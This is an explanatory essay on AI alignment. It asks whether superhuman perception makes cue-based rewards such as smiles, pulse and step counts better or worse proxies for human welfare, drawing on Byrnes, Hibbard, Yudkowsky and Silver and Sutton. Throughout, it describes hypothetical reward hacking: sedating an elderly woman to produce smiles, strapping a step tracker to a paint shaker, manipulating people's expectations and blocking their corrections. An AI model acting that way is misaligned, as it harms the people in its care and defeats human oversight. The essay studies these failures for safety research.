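# Whether Superhuman Perception Makes Outward Signs a Better or Worse Measure of Human Welfare for AI

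## How a brain-like AI could be rewarded for signs of human welfare

In reinforcement learning, a piece of code called the reward function scores what happens, and the AI gradually learns to act in ways that raise the score. If the AI is meant to look after people, the obvious things to score are outward signs of how they are doing, such as smiles, tone of voice, heart rate and the look of a situation. Humans read these signs imperfectly, and a future AI might read them much better. One view is that sharper perception would make the signs a closer guide to how people really are. The opposite view is that an AI with superhuman perception would also be a superhuman planner, and would find more ways to produce the signs without making people better off.

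A care robot might live with Marta, who is eighty and recovering from a hip operation, and receive a positive reward whenever she appears happy. This works most days. She appears happy when the pain has eased or her daughter Ines has phoned, so the robot learns to keep track of her tablets and to remind Ines to phone. But Marta also smiles at the visiting nurse while her hip is hurting, because she doesn't like to make a fuss. And a large enough dose of morphine would make her look contented whatever else was going wrong.

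Welfare means how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or goods such as health and friendship that might count even if one doesn't enjoy them. Marta's smile doesn't guarantee any of these. The smile is a cue, an observable sign that usually accompanies a state of welfare. The robot's reward is a cue-based proxy, a signal that its designers compute from cues and use in place of welfare. A staged cue is one that somebody or something produces without the welfare that normally goes with it, like the smile for the nurse. The morphine smile is another example, though a strict hedonist might disagree.

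Bill Hibbard suggested a reward like this in 2001, proposing that machines should find human happiness rewarding and recognize it from faces and voices. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, have sketched a modern version in which a user might ask an agent for better fitness and a neural network would compute the reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Silver has also talked on a podcast about an AI whose overall goal is human well-being and which detects people's signals of distress and happiness. Both passages appear in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks the plan would end in disaster.

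### The parts of a brain-like AI

Byrnes has also given the fullest account of how a reward could come to depend on someone else's feelings. He thinks the human brain runs a form of reinforcement learning, and that someone will eventually build an AI that works similarly and can invent technologies and carry out complex projects. He calls this brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nobody has built one, so there is no direct evidence about how Marta's robot would behave, only reasoning from the design and analogies with humans, mice and geese.

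The robot's world model is its learned picture of how things are and what would follow from its actions. It includes facts such as that Marta takes her tablets with breakfast and that rain makes the front step slippery. The planner searches for actions that it expects to score well, and the reward function does the scoring. The reward function is a small piece of code, but it has a large effect on what the system learns to do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a board-game program. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it becomes superhuman at winning, but if the two signs are swapped, the same learning algorithm becomes superhuman at losing.

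The design also includes a value function, which is easy to confuse with the reward function. In the textbook version, the reward comes only after something has happened, which is too late for choosing between plans. The planner therefore uses the value function, a learned estimate of how rewarding a plan will be. Training keeps moving this estimate towards the actual rewards, but the two can differ, especially for plans unlike anything the system has tried. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug for fear of addiction. The drug would produce plenty of reward, but the person refuses it because the value function rates taking it as a bad plan. Similarly, the conduct of Marta's robot depends on what it has learned to expect from the reward function. Experience corrects a wrong expectation only after the robot has acted, which may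 be too late if the plan was to tamper with the reward function.

### Why nobody can simply write "welfare" into the code

Ideally, the robot would be rewarded for Marta's welfare itself rather than for her smiles. A capable robot's world model would probably come to contain something that corresponds to her welfare, but it would be hard to find. A programmer writes the reward function in source code, whereas the world model is learned from experience and consists of an enormous number of unlabeled entries. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes caricatures one such entry as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". A programmer who wanted to add a point whenever Marta's welfare rises would not know which entries to refer to in the code.

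Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, gave the general form of this difficulty its name, the symbol grounding problem. The problem is to explain how symbols inside a mind or machine come to refer to anything outside it. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory, draws the connection.

According to Byrnes, evolution faced the same difficulty. *Two subsystems* (2022), from his introductory series on brain-like AGI, divides the brain into two parts. The first, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, starts out producing useless output and learns everything useful within a lifetime, including the world model. The second, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by the genome, including those that generate reward.

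*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), a later post in the series, gives the example of an acquaintance named Rita who says something about politics which implies that she thinks you're stupid. The remark stings because the pattern of firing in your cortex that represents it has set off a hardwired reaction. The genome cannot have connected those neurons to the reaction in advance, because which neurons come to represent Rita and her politics depends on your experiences. Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't explain much, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that marks right answers as right, and the origin of that signal is what has to be explained.

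Byrnes's solution starts with a second sensory system. A mouse runs from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird. The genome cannot connect the circuit for running away to the visual cortex, because the visual cortex learns its patterns from scratch and may store this one anywhere or not at all. So the mouse has another visual processor, the superior colliculus in the brainstem, whose crude pattern detectors have known locations and outputs. Byrnes disagrees with people who consider this duplication sloppy design, and in *Two subsystems* he would give an AGI two sensory systems as well. In Marta's robot, the counterpart of the superior colliculus is the detector, the part of the reward function that determines whether a cue is present. It is separate from the world model, even though both may take input from the same camera.

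A crude detector can train a more precise one. Goslings follow whatever salient object they see between roughly 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is nearly always their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a simple detector in the bird's brainstem responds to anything vaguely mother-like, and that its signal trains a separate predictor to recognise this particular object in detail. On this account, the predictor stops changing when the imprinting period ends. Hardwired circuits can use its output because the genome determined in advance where that output would go. Byrnes offers this as a plausible account and admits that he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply.

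### The human circuit, as Byrnes reconstructs it

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that human sympathy has more stages. For example, these stages occur in Ines as she walks through her mother's front door.

Ines's brainstem contains innate detectors for human faces, voices, ways of walking and kinds of touch, and Byrnes thinks there is one for receiving eye contact too. The detectors are rough, and he imagines the visual ones responding to fairly simple arrangements of blobs and motion, with false alarms and misses, well below the standard of a modern image classifier. When a detector fires, it switches on a signal that he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species). This signal indicates that Ines has a person in mind but carries no information about how Marta is.

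The next component, the short-term predictor, lets the signal work when no person is in view. It is a small learning system that takes concepts in the world model as input and learns to predict a built-in reaction. In the standard example, a detector responds to a spider's skittering, the body jumps, and the predictor learns which thoughts were active at the time. Later, the word "spider" or news that there is one behind you sets off the jump, because the predictor's output can trigger the reaction by itself. In the same way, the "thinking of a conspecific" signal can come on while Ines is still on the train, thinking about her mother.

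Byrnes proposes that the response to thoughts of an absent person doesn't wear off because the predictor updates only while the detectors are picking up an actual person. The rest of the time, it keeps producing outputs but learns nothing. *Reward Function Design* (2025) sets out this explanation briefly. An ordinary learner would soon learn that thoughts of an absent person come with no detector signal, and would stop responding to them. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* (2025) that closing your eyes would then cure a fear of spiders.

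So far Ines's brainstem has registered a person but no feeling. Ordinarily the concepts for feelings in her world model have to fit the signals from her own body. Byrnes proposes that the "thinking of a conspecific" signal briefly withdraws attention from those bodily signals. The feeling concepts then settle on whatever fits the rest of her thoughts, which are about Marta. A predictor trained on Ines's own pain now fires for her mother's. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, which is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. He concedes that the name may oversell it, since the mechanism requires only a learned association between what Ines sees and the concept of a feeling.

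Not every predictor does this. Byrnes imagines a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor of stress takes sights and situations as its input, and learns that a conversation with Zoe will be stressful for *him*. Another takes feeling concepts as its input and learns only from his own bodily states, but it also responds when Zoe seems stressed. If an engineer copied the first predictor into Marta's robot, the robot would track how well things were going for itself.

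The last stage turns the reading into pleasure or displeasure. Byrnes draws it as a circuit diagram, but a product conveys the arrangement:

reward = *c* × *f* × *a* × *p*

Here *c* is 1 when the "thinking of a conspecific" signal is on and 0 otherwise, and *p* is how pleased the other person seems to be, negative if they seem displeased. The factor *a* grows with how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. The same circuit produces compassion for friends, for whom *f* is positive, and spite towards enemies, for whom *f* is negative. Byrnes suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that the easy choice for an AI would be to make *f* always positive, though he isn't certain that spite can be removed without disturbing the rest.

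When *f* is positive, the result is what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, which is close to what Marta's robot has. (When the other person is also thinking about you, as they generally are during eye contact, the same circuit makes their good opinion rewarding, which Byrnes treats separately as Approval Reward.) The word "seems" in the description of *p* is important because Sympathy Reward, according to *Social drives 1*, tracks how another person seems to be doing, which can differ from how they are doing. A good actor can exploit this difference, and so can the sympathetic person, by looking away from suffering or finding reasons to think the sufferer is fine.

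### How sure anyone is about this

All of this is a hypothesis, and Byrnes is more confident in some parts than others. He considers the two-part brain, the grounding problem, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid", and he feels "pretty good" about the attention mechanism and the brief reading of another's feeling. He describes the final stage, in which the reading becomes compassion or spite, as much newer, speculative and oversimplified at best. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy the circuit, because the final stage is the one that would produce compassion. In May 2026 he posted a preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which he still presents as a sketch.

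Asterisk is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". The supporting evidence there is real but general, and none of it tests the compassion circuit. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had packed many separate instincts into them, and experimenters have traced hypothalamic circuits for loneliness and mating in mice. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special machinery, because a brain that has learned to value its own good states will naturally respond to similar states in others. If so, a learned reward model might give an AI some sympathy without a dedicated circuit. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily attach quite different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. If he is right, an AI without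 the circuit will understand Marta's pain and be indifferent to it.

For the circuit to work in a robot, the robot needs concepts of human emotions that the reward function can find. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers giving the AI human-like emotions of its own, or letting it watch a great deal of video and then having programmers search its world model for the emotion concepts and label them by hand. Byrnes leans towards labelling, but the programmers must then decide whether to keep training the predictors. If they do, they run into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it under hard optimisation, and the AI eventually reaches circumstances where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world keeps changing and the old labels slowly lose their meaning.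 Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable but leans towards continuing if forced to choose.

### Where better perception could go in

"Superhuman perception" could mean a better detector, a better world model for the predictors to read, or better information available to the planner about what the detector accepts. These improvements are very different for Marta.

Suppose the engineers fit a better detector, one that can tell the smile Marta puts on for the nurse from a smile of pleasure by the muscles around her eyes and a catch in her voice. The robot's reward now drops when she puts on a brave face, and over time its value function shifts to rank easing her pain above coaxing out a smile. Byrnes expects conventional machine learning to supply the detectors for an AGI, and the brain's own are so rough that a machine could outdo them without any breakthrough. But even a better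 detector only picks up signs of how Marta feels. If she is beaming because a phone scammer taking down her bank details has told her she's won a lottery, the best detector would correctly register that she is happy, but it would miss the fraud.

A better world model would catch the fraud. The robot overhears the call and works out that Marta is about to lose her savings. But knowing about someone's plight doesn't by itself motivate anybody to help. Byrnes points out that hunters and soldiers use their understanding of their targets' minds when trying to kill them. If the reward function depends only on Marta's face, the robot can understand the fraud perfectly and still collect its reward. If predictors instead read the world model and feed the reward, the reward becomes at least partly belief-based, meaning that it depends on what the AI takes Marta's state to be. Even then, the social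 instincts in Byrnes's circuit respond directly only to feelings that one attributes to the other person, and Marta feels wonderful for now. The robot's displeasure would have to come from imagining how she'll feel when she finds out. If it expected her never to find out, there might be none.

The planner could also learn more about what the detector accepts while the detector and the predictors stay the same. The robot might discover that Marta's face scores higher in warm light from the left, that one old comedy programme keeps her smiling for twenty minutes, and that a second tablet works better than the programme. It would then have more ways to set off the detector, which would be no more accurate than before. Some of these ways are harmless and one or two are even kind, but nothing in the search favours those over the extra tablet.

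Engineers cannot freely choose among these improvements in a brain-like design. They could upgrade the detector alone because it is a separate processor, but the predictors and the planner share a world model. A robot that can model Marta well enough to detect when she is hiding distress can also predict what would make her hide it. This is an inference from the architecture that no experiment on such a system has tested, but it explains how both views about superhuman perception can start from the same fact.

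### Two meanings of "reliable"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "reliable", which can mean two things here. One is that a cue is accurate in situations that arise naturally. For example, on ordinary afternoons in Marta's flat, a high score nearly always goes with a good afternoon. The other is that the cue is accurate in situations the AI has chosen because they score well. A cue may easily be reliable in the first sense but not in the second.

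Goslings are poor at recognizing mothers, since they will accept a boot, but in the wild their method works very well because hardly anything else of the right sort is near a nest 13 hours after hatching. It fails when an experimenter chooses what they see. Goslings don't go looking for boots, however, whereas an AI rewarded for cues has a reason to look for the equivalent of a boot. Step counts pose the same problem for Silver and Sutton's fitness agent. A wearable tracker counts a person's steps tolerably well while the person is wearing it, but Byrnes suggests that the agent could get a higher score by taking the tracker away and strapping it to a paint shaker. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. No amount of testing on people out for a walk would have revealed the weakness.

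Some invented numbers show how much the two senses can differ. Say the detector wrongly registers a good afternoon once in a thousand ordinary afternoons. If the robot can think of 50,000 ways to spend this afternoon, and the same error rate holds among them, about fifty would score as good without being good. The robot picks the highest scorer rather than a random one, so if even one of the fifty outscores the best afternoon that really is good, Marta gets an afternoon that isn't good. The figure of 99.9 per cent is true but gives almost no information about her afternoon. A detector ten times as accurate would still leave about five bad candidates, and the improvement helps only if none of them scores highest.

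Evidence about faces and voices can therefore bear on one sense of reliability without bearing on the other. Researchers can measure natural reliability with recordings of people going about their lives. To measure reliability under selection, they need something that actively searches for high scores, and the result holds only for searchers about as strong as the one they used.

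## The case that sharper perception makes the signs more trustworthy

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted machines to have "unconditional love for all humans" as their primary emotion. In his 2001 article, he proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into a much more intelligent machine, so that human happiness reinforces its behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, thought the plan was hopeless, and he quotes its key passage in full in his blog post *Magical Categories*. The detector in Marta's robot would be the simple machine in this plan.

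In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used the plan as an example of technical failure. He asked whether an AI with this reward would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, that this assumed an absurdly poor detector. He wrote that by the time anybody can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build recognition that would "exceed the recognition accuracy of current humans". People can easily tell a smiley from a face, so a better recogniser would too.

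In the web page *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because its AI is intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy yet can't tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had judged reinforcement learning by the failures of one primitive kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning, as Hibbard understood it, only separates an AI's motives from its means of pursuing them, and leaves open which algorithm does the learning. The faults of an old classifier would therefore be weak evidence about a superintelligence.

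The contradiction is weaker than it looks because the detector and the world model are separate parts. An AI could know that a smiley isn't a person and still collect reward from a detector that accepts it. Hibbard's prediction about accuracy avoids this problem because it is about the detector itself. But it fits badly with the 2001 plan, in which the recognition comes from "relatively simple machines" that engineers build before the intelligent one. His prediction requires the detector to improve along with the rest of the system, and by 2004 he had a design that would allow this.

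### Recognition that keeps learning

The 2004 design, which Hibbard quotes in his email, has two learning processes. One learns to recognise humans and whether they are happy, and its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises. The other learns how to act, and its reward is human happiness as judged by the recogniser. Suppose the robot decides that Marta is enjoying the radio, and she says she isn't. The recogniser loses reward and changes, and after that the robot gets less reward for playing the radio. Hibbard thought people work in a similar way, since other people's expressions matter to us and we never stop learning to read them.

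Hibbard gave up fixed recognition because the world was going to change, "especially under the influence of machine intelligence". A detector trained on one decade's faces may misread the next decade's. Marta might have a stroke that leaves half her face slack, or start wearing a headset that covers her eyes. In a second *Re: Two draft papers* email (2006), sent ten days after the first, Hibbard imagined a larger change, that people might be happier in other physical forms. A fixed recogniser could stop recognising them as people. He supposed that the superintelligence might foresee this and modify itself to keep recognising them, and he asked why the designers shouldn't build in continued learning from the start. By then he repudiated the hard-wiring in the 2001 article and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from it.

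Byrnes faces the same choice over his hand-labelled emotion concepts, and he too leans towards letting the training continue. Hibbard was much more comfortable with continued training, because he trusted human agreement to keep the recogniser from going wrong. Yudkowsky had objected that nothing in a picture determines which category it belongs in. Hibbard answered that people agree about categories well enough to understand each other, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI will learn the same categories if it is rewarded for agreeing with people. Borderline cases would remain, as they do among humans, but nearly everybody agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a person.

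This argument by analogy with human learners is fairly good as far as recognition goes. Its weakness is the source of the agreement, since the recogniser takes its corrections from whoever it currently recognises as human. A mistake about who is human therefore also changes who gets to correct it. Agreement is also itself a cue, and Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would manufacture it.

Hibbard didn't think accurate recognition was enough, either. The second email also lists conditions he wanted any fair criticism of his ideas to include. The AI would rate a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it never gains by killing someone miserable. It would combine people's happiness by something like an average, so that it has no incentive to change the number of people, and would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long term.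 Most of these conditions have nothing to do with how clearly the AI sees people. Even an AI with perfect perception could raise the average by killing unhappy people unless its reward ruled that out.

### Intelligence as the ability to abstract

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote in a 2008 comment under Yudkowsky's post that maximising happy faces was a poor goal, "too shallow to reflect the underlying intent". But he agreed with what he took to be Hibbard's underlying theme, for the more theoretical reason that he saw the ability to form reliable deep abstractions as a key to intelligence, and perhaps *the* key.

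Legg was drawing on a formal definition of intelligence that he had worked out with Marcus Hutter. It scores an agent π by how well it does across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over the environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment, so simple environments count for more. There are too many environments for an agent to do well on this measure by memorising them, so it has to find the short description behind what it observes. In the comment, Legg treats this kind of compression as the source of abstraction. A superintelligent machine would score very highly, so it must be very good at compression.

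In Marta's flat, the short description "her hip hurts" accounts for her slow walk, broken sleep, sharpness on the phone and the particular smile she gives the nurse. A robot that put Marta in the same category as the smiley sticker on her fridge would mispredict nearly everything about both. Legg concluded that a superintelligence would be too intelligent to fill the world with happy faces by accident because it couldn't distinguish smiling faces from happy people.

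He also conceded that a machine this clever might still set out to fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal. His argument is about what the machine knows, not its goals. If he is right, an AI is unlikely to cause disaster by mistaking smileys for people. But the argument doesn't apply to an AI that understands the difference and whose reward still depends on the faces.

### Learning values as well as faces

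In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) disputed Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. One of his examples is that an AI without our dislike of boredom might design a future consisting of one excellent moment repeated forever. Grace replied that this shows only what happens when you set a whole component of value to zero. By that standard human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face.

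A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and Grace thinks an adult writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom in a similar way. Machine learning systems learn from a great many examples, so they don't leave out the nose, and the errors they do make are smaller and of another kind. Grace looked at a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist, and displayed eight of them without picking out the good ones. Hardly any of the faces on the site were obviously misshapen, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thought that if AI learned her values as well as it has learned faces, it might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

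Grace calls the distance between human goals and the goals an AI learns *d*. It needn't be zero, because people's values also differ from one another and we don't usually regard that as a catastrophe. More data should make *d* smaller. Ordinary error from having a limited number of examples could make it larger. *d* could also be almost anything if people accidentally create an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals. Grace offered her essay as a list of gaps in the case for catastrophe, and said that some of them could probably be filled.

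Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong commenter who favours reverse-engineering the brain, defended her argument. He reasoned that if a network can learn a detailed model of faces from photographs, it may also learn a detailed model of happiness from faces, voices and body language, as Hibbard had proposed. Cannell thought that Yudkowsky had implicitly predicted that such learning would yield only superficial imitations, and that deep learning had proved him wrong. Another commenter asked where Yudkowsky had predicted this, since in 2008 he had allowed for an AI that makes very realistic sculptures of faces. Cannell replied that the AI in that scenario is a superintelligence, while he meant the earlier system that people would use to define the superintelligence's goals.

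In that reply, Cannell says a powerful AI will eventually learn what people value anyway, but by then the knowledge will only be part of its world model and won't affect its goals. Designers therefore need a robust model of human values before the AI becomes superhuman, so they can build its goals from it. He accepts that understanding people doesn't make an AI care about them, but he thinks good machine learning gives designers a model worth using. He says the outcome depends on the system, and he is more hopeful about one that copies the brain's mechanisms for altruism.

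The success with faces is evidence that AI could learn to recognize human welfare, but only by analogy, since a photograph shows a face and doesn't show whether its owner's life is going well. It is weaker evidence that what the AI learned would work as a reward. A portrait generator produces typical faces, like the ones it learned from, while a planner with a face-based reward would do something much closer to searching for the image that scores highest as a face.

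### Rewards from pulse, sleep and complaints

The most recent version of this argument is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* by Silver and Sutton (2025), who helped create modern reinforcement learning. They object that when companies train language models, an expert typically judges an answer before anybody has acted on it, so the AI can't get credit for a good idea that the expert fails to appreciate. They would rather use "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens when someone acts on the answer. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from the people who ate the cake, rather than from an expert who read the recipe. Their other examples include exam results, resting heart rate, tiredness after exercise and people's own reports of how much a headache hurts.

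This looks like an improvement for Marta. Her doctor might approve a gentle exercise plan that keeps her awake with pain, and a reward based on her sleep would reflect the plan's failure.

A single measure can still go badly wrong. When Silver discussed the idea on a DeepMind podcast, the presenter Hannah Fry pointed out that an AI told to minimise her resting heart rate might decide that zero was an excellent result. Silver and Sutton's answer is to let the user's feedback adjust the reward, in what they call bi-level optimisation. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum,

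reward = *w*₁ × (heart rate score) + *w*₂ × (sleep score) + *w*₃ × (step score)

although they would allow a neural network to combine the signals in more complicated ways. At the lower level, the AI learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward under the current weights. At the upper level, a second process changes the weights to make the user more satisfied. If *w*₃ starts out large, the robot may march Marta up and down the corridor until her hip aches. She complains, *w*₃ falls, and a measure of pain may join the sum. The user doesn't need to say much, because each complaint redirects a great deal of learning that the AI does by itself.

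Silver and Sutton see a safety advantage in an AI that learns continually, because it could notice that its behaviour is causing concern or distress and change course. People could also correct a bad reward function by trial and error. Silver and Sutton suggest that, in the well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, signs of human concern would lead to a change in the reward long before the AI finished. Silver said on the podcast that an AI that reads distress and happiness signals would choose a different combination of measures as soon as the paperclips began to upset people, according to Byrnes's transcription in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes objects that the AI could also force people to give off happier signals, or modify them so that they do.

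Silver said on the podcast that he didn't want to claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. His paper with Sutton presents the adaptive reward as one approach that "may" work, with "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and doesn't test it. The successes they cite for reinforcement learning come largely from games, simulators and formal mathematics, where the reward is precise, and they acknowledge that the step to loosely defined goals in the real world is the hard one. Their proposal also relies on people intervening, but they acknowledge that people have fewer chances to do so when an AI acts by itself over long periods.

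Silver has since left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, as Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*. According to Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor backing the company, Ineffable is building agents that learn continuously and discover new knowledge for themselves. Such agents will need rewards from somewhere other than human examples.

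### The argument in five premises

These arguments form a single case, though each writer makes only part of it. The labels show whether a premise concerns recognition (how accurately the system reads people) or motivation (what the AI ends up trying to bring about).

1. Finer perception picks up more information about how a person is doing. (Recognition)
2. Many cues are harder to fake together than one cue is to fake alone. (Recognition)
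3. Knowledge of the context exposes fakes that the cues alone would miss. (Recognition)
4. People notice the remaining errors and correct them. (Recognition and motivation)
5. The AI comes to want the welfare that it recognises, rather than the signs of it. (Motivation)

A sharp picture of Marta's face must contain at least as much information about her as a blurred one, because anyone who has the sharp picture can blur it. Adding a recording of her voice can't reduce the information either, since a system can ignore the recording. This guarantee lasts only while her expressions arise the way they did when the detector learned to read them. If the robot starts causing her expressions itself, a sharp picture of her smile may reveal less about her welfare than a blurred one used to.

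The optimistic case is most persuasive when many cues would have to be faked. Marta can smile for the nurse, but she would find it harder to steady her voice and slow her pulse as well, and she can't decide to sleep through the night. A robot that needs high scores on all of these would have to fake each one separately, and at some point treating her pain would be easier. Even a purely selfish robot would then have a reason to help her. But this argument holds only if the cues have to be faked one at a time, and morphine changes her face, voice, pulse and sleep together. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought the smiley faces were a silly example for roughly this reason, and suggested a drug in the water supply that makes everybody profoundly content.

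Context can resolve some cases like that. A robot that saw Marta take three times her normal dose has good reason to distrust the smile that follows. If Legg's argument is right, a very intelligent AI would be extremely good at such inferences. But the inferences make the reward more accurate only if the reward function has access to them, which depends on how engineers connect it to the world model.

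For an error to be corrected, a human with ordinary eyesight has to notice it, however sharp the AI's perception has become. Marta is unlikely to complain about being sedated while she is sedated. The AI also has to allow the correction, which depends on its motivation. Hibbard's recogniser and Silver and Sutton's adjustable weights both depend on people continuing to complain and on the AI not interfering with their complaints.

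The first three premises don't imply the fifth, which Legg explicitly leaves open. Cannell tries to make it true by putting the learned model of human values into the AI's goals early on, and Hibbard by making recognised happiness the basic reward. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so nobody has been able to observe whether a reward of that kind would produce an AI that wants people to be well.

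### When the AI changes the person

Hibbard eventually described a danger that better recognition can't remove. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015, first posted in 2014), he calls it "corrupting the reward generator". When an AI's reward comes from people's happiness, those people are the reward generator, and the AI can corrupt it by changing them. Marta's robot could spend a year teaching her to expect less, until a cup of tea pleased her as much as a visit from Ines once did. Her smiles would be sincere, and a perfect detector would score them correctly. Hibbard warns in the preface that people might not realise a manipulative AI was causing their troubles.

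Recognition that keeps learning doesn't prevent this problem and may make it worse, because it adapts to the altered Marta as readily as to one who has changed by herself. Hibbard proposes that the AI evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. Today's Marta, who wants her daughter to visit, would then judge next year's arrangements. He argues that this avoids the problem, though he describes the book as a snapshot of ongoing research and not the final answer. But people also change for good reasons, and an AI that consulted only today's Marta could hold her to wishes she had sensibly outgrown. Hibbard discusses the values of an evolving humanity in the same chapter.

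## The case that stronger planning separates the signs from welfare

*Magical Categories* makes two objections to Hibbard's plan. The first is that a set of labelled smiles doesn't determine what an AI will later count as a smile. The second is that an AI that recognised smiles perfectly would still be dangerous once it was powerful enough to manufacture them. Readers often confuse the two, and commenters under Grace's essay were still arguing in 2022 about which one Yudkowsky had meant. The difference matters here because superhuman perception can help only with the first.

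### What a set of examples leaves open

Yudkowsky starts with a story about the US Army that may not be true. Researchers took 100 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of empty forest. They trained a neural network on half of them, and it sorted the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried the network on photos of its own and found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all their tank photos on cloudy days and all their forest photos on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their test couldn't reveal the mistake because the photos they had held back followed the same pattern.

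Labelled images leave a lot of room for such mistakes. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. If a concept is a rule that sorts every possible image into "smile" or "not a smile", there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so a million labels would reduce the exponent, 2^65,536, by only a million, barely changing it. Which of the remaining concepts the network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others before it has seen any data.

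In Yudkowsky's toy example, the training data has three smiles marked as positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked as negative. Later the AI comes across a molecular smiley face. One rule that fits all the training data counts it as a smile, and another doesn't. People immediately reject it. Yudkowsky thinks this is because they know they don't want a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces, and the training pictures don't contain that knowledge. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

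Hibbard answered that a superintelligence could surely tell a smiley from a person. In a June 2006 email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky agreed that it could, but said this was beside the point. Telling two pictures apart is easy, since a program only has to check whether the pixels differ, but classifying them as the designers would have requires information that isn't in either picture. He thought a neural network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks if it had learned from the same photos.

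This objection has weakened somewhat since 2008. Yudkowsky compared Hibbard's plan to training a neural network on winning and losing chess moves and expecting it to play chess. AlphaZero later learned chess by training a network on games against itself, although it also relies on searching through possible moves. Large networks have inductive biases that match human categories fairly well, as Grace's generated faces suggest. Richer perception probably helps too, because a system that sees Marta's whole day has more ways to distinguish a smile from sunlight.

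Cases remain hard when people themselves haven't yet decided how to classify them. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, the American woman whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. An AI could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder, since nobody there was on life support. Similarly, if a surgeon offered Marta an implant that kept her cheerful whatever happened, recordings of her ordinary afternoons, however sharp, wouldn't show whether the resulting smiles should count as signs of her welfare.

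### A perfect smile detector

Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard gets everything he asked for, an AI whose concept covers exactly the human facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is superintelligent and has its own nanotechnology, it takes people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and starts copying them.

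The faces in this lurid scenario are human and they are smiling, so it involves no mistake about what a smile is. In Marta's flat, a robot that can only fetch tablets and dial Ines's number has few ways to make Marta smile without also doing her some good. A robot that can order drugs has more such ways. Checking her pulse and voice as well as her smile may not help for long, because a stronger planner is more likely to find something, such as morphine, that changes all three.

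Yudkowsky also thought that Hibbard's revised design, in which human agreement trains the recogniser, would fail. He imagined the AI mass-producing whatever it classed as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!", and in the email he pictured tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" This reply is weaker than the one about faces because it again assumes a recogniser that makes mistakes. A good enough recogniser of agreement would reject the speakers, but it would still accept agreement from a real person whom the AI had frightened or drugged, so no improvement in accuracy would answer that version of the objection.

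The argument has a gap, though, because the detector determines what the AI gets rewarded for, and the AI needn't come to want exactly that. *The alignment problem* (2022), another post in Byrnes's introductory series, explains why the reward history doesn't settle what the AI will want. A system that has been caught every time it lied can't tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. Similarly, "I want Marta to be well" and "I want Marta's face to look like that" fit the robot's experience equally well as long as helping her has been the only way to change her face. The problem of unseen cases therefore applies to goals too, and it is worst for an intelligent planner, which keeps coming up with plans that its value function has never had to judge.

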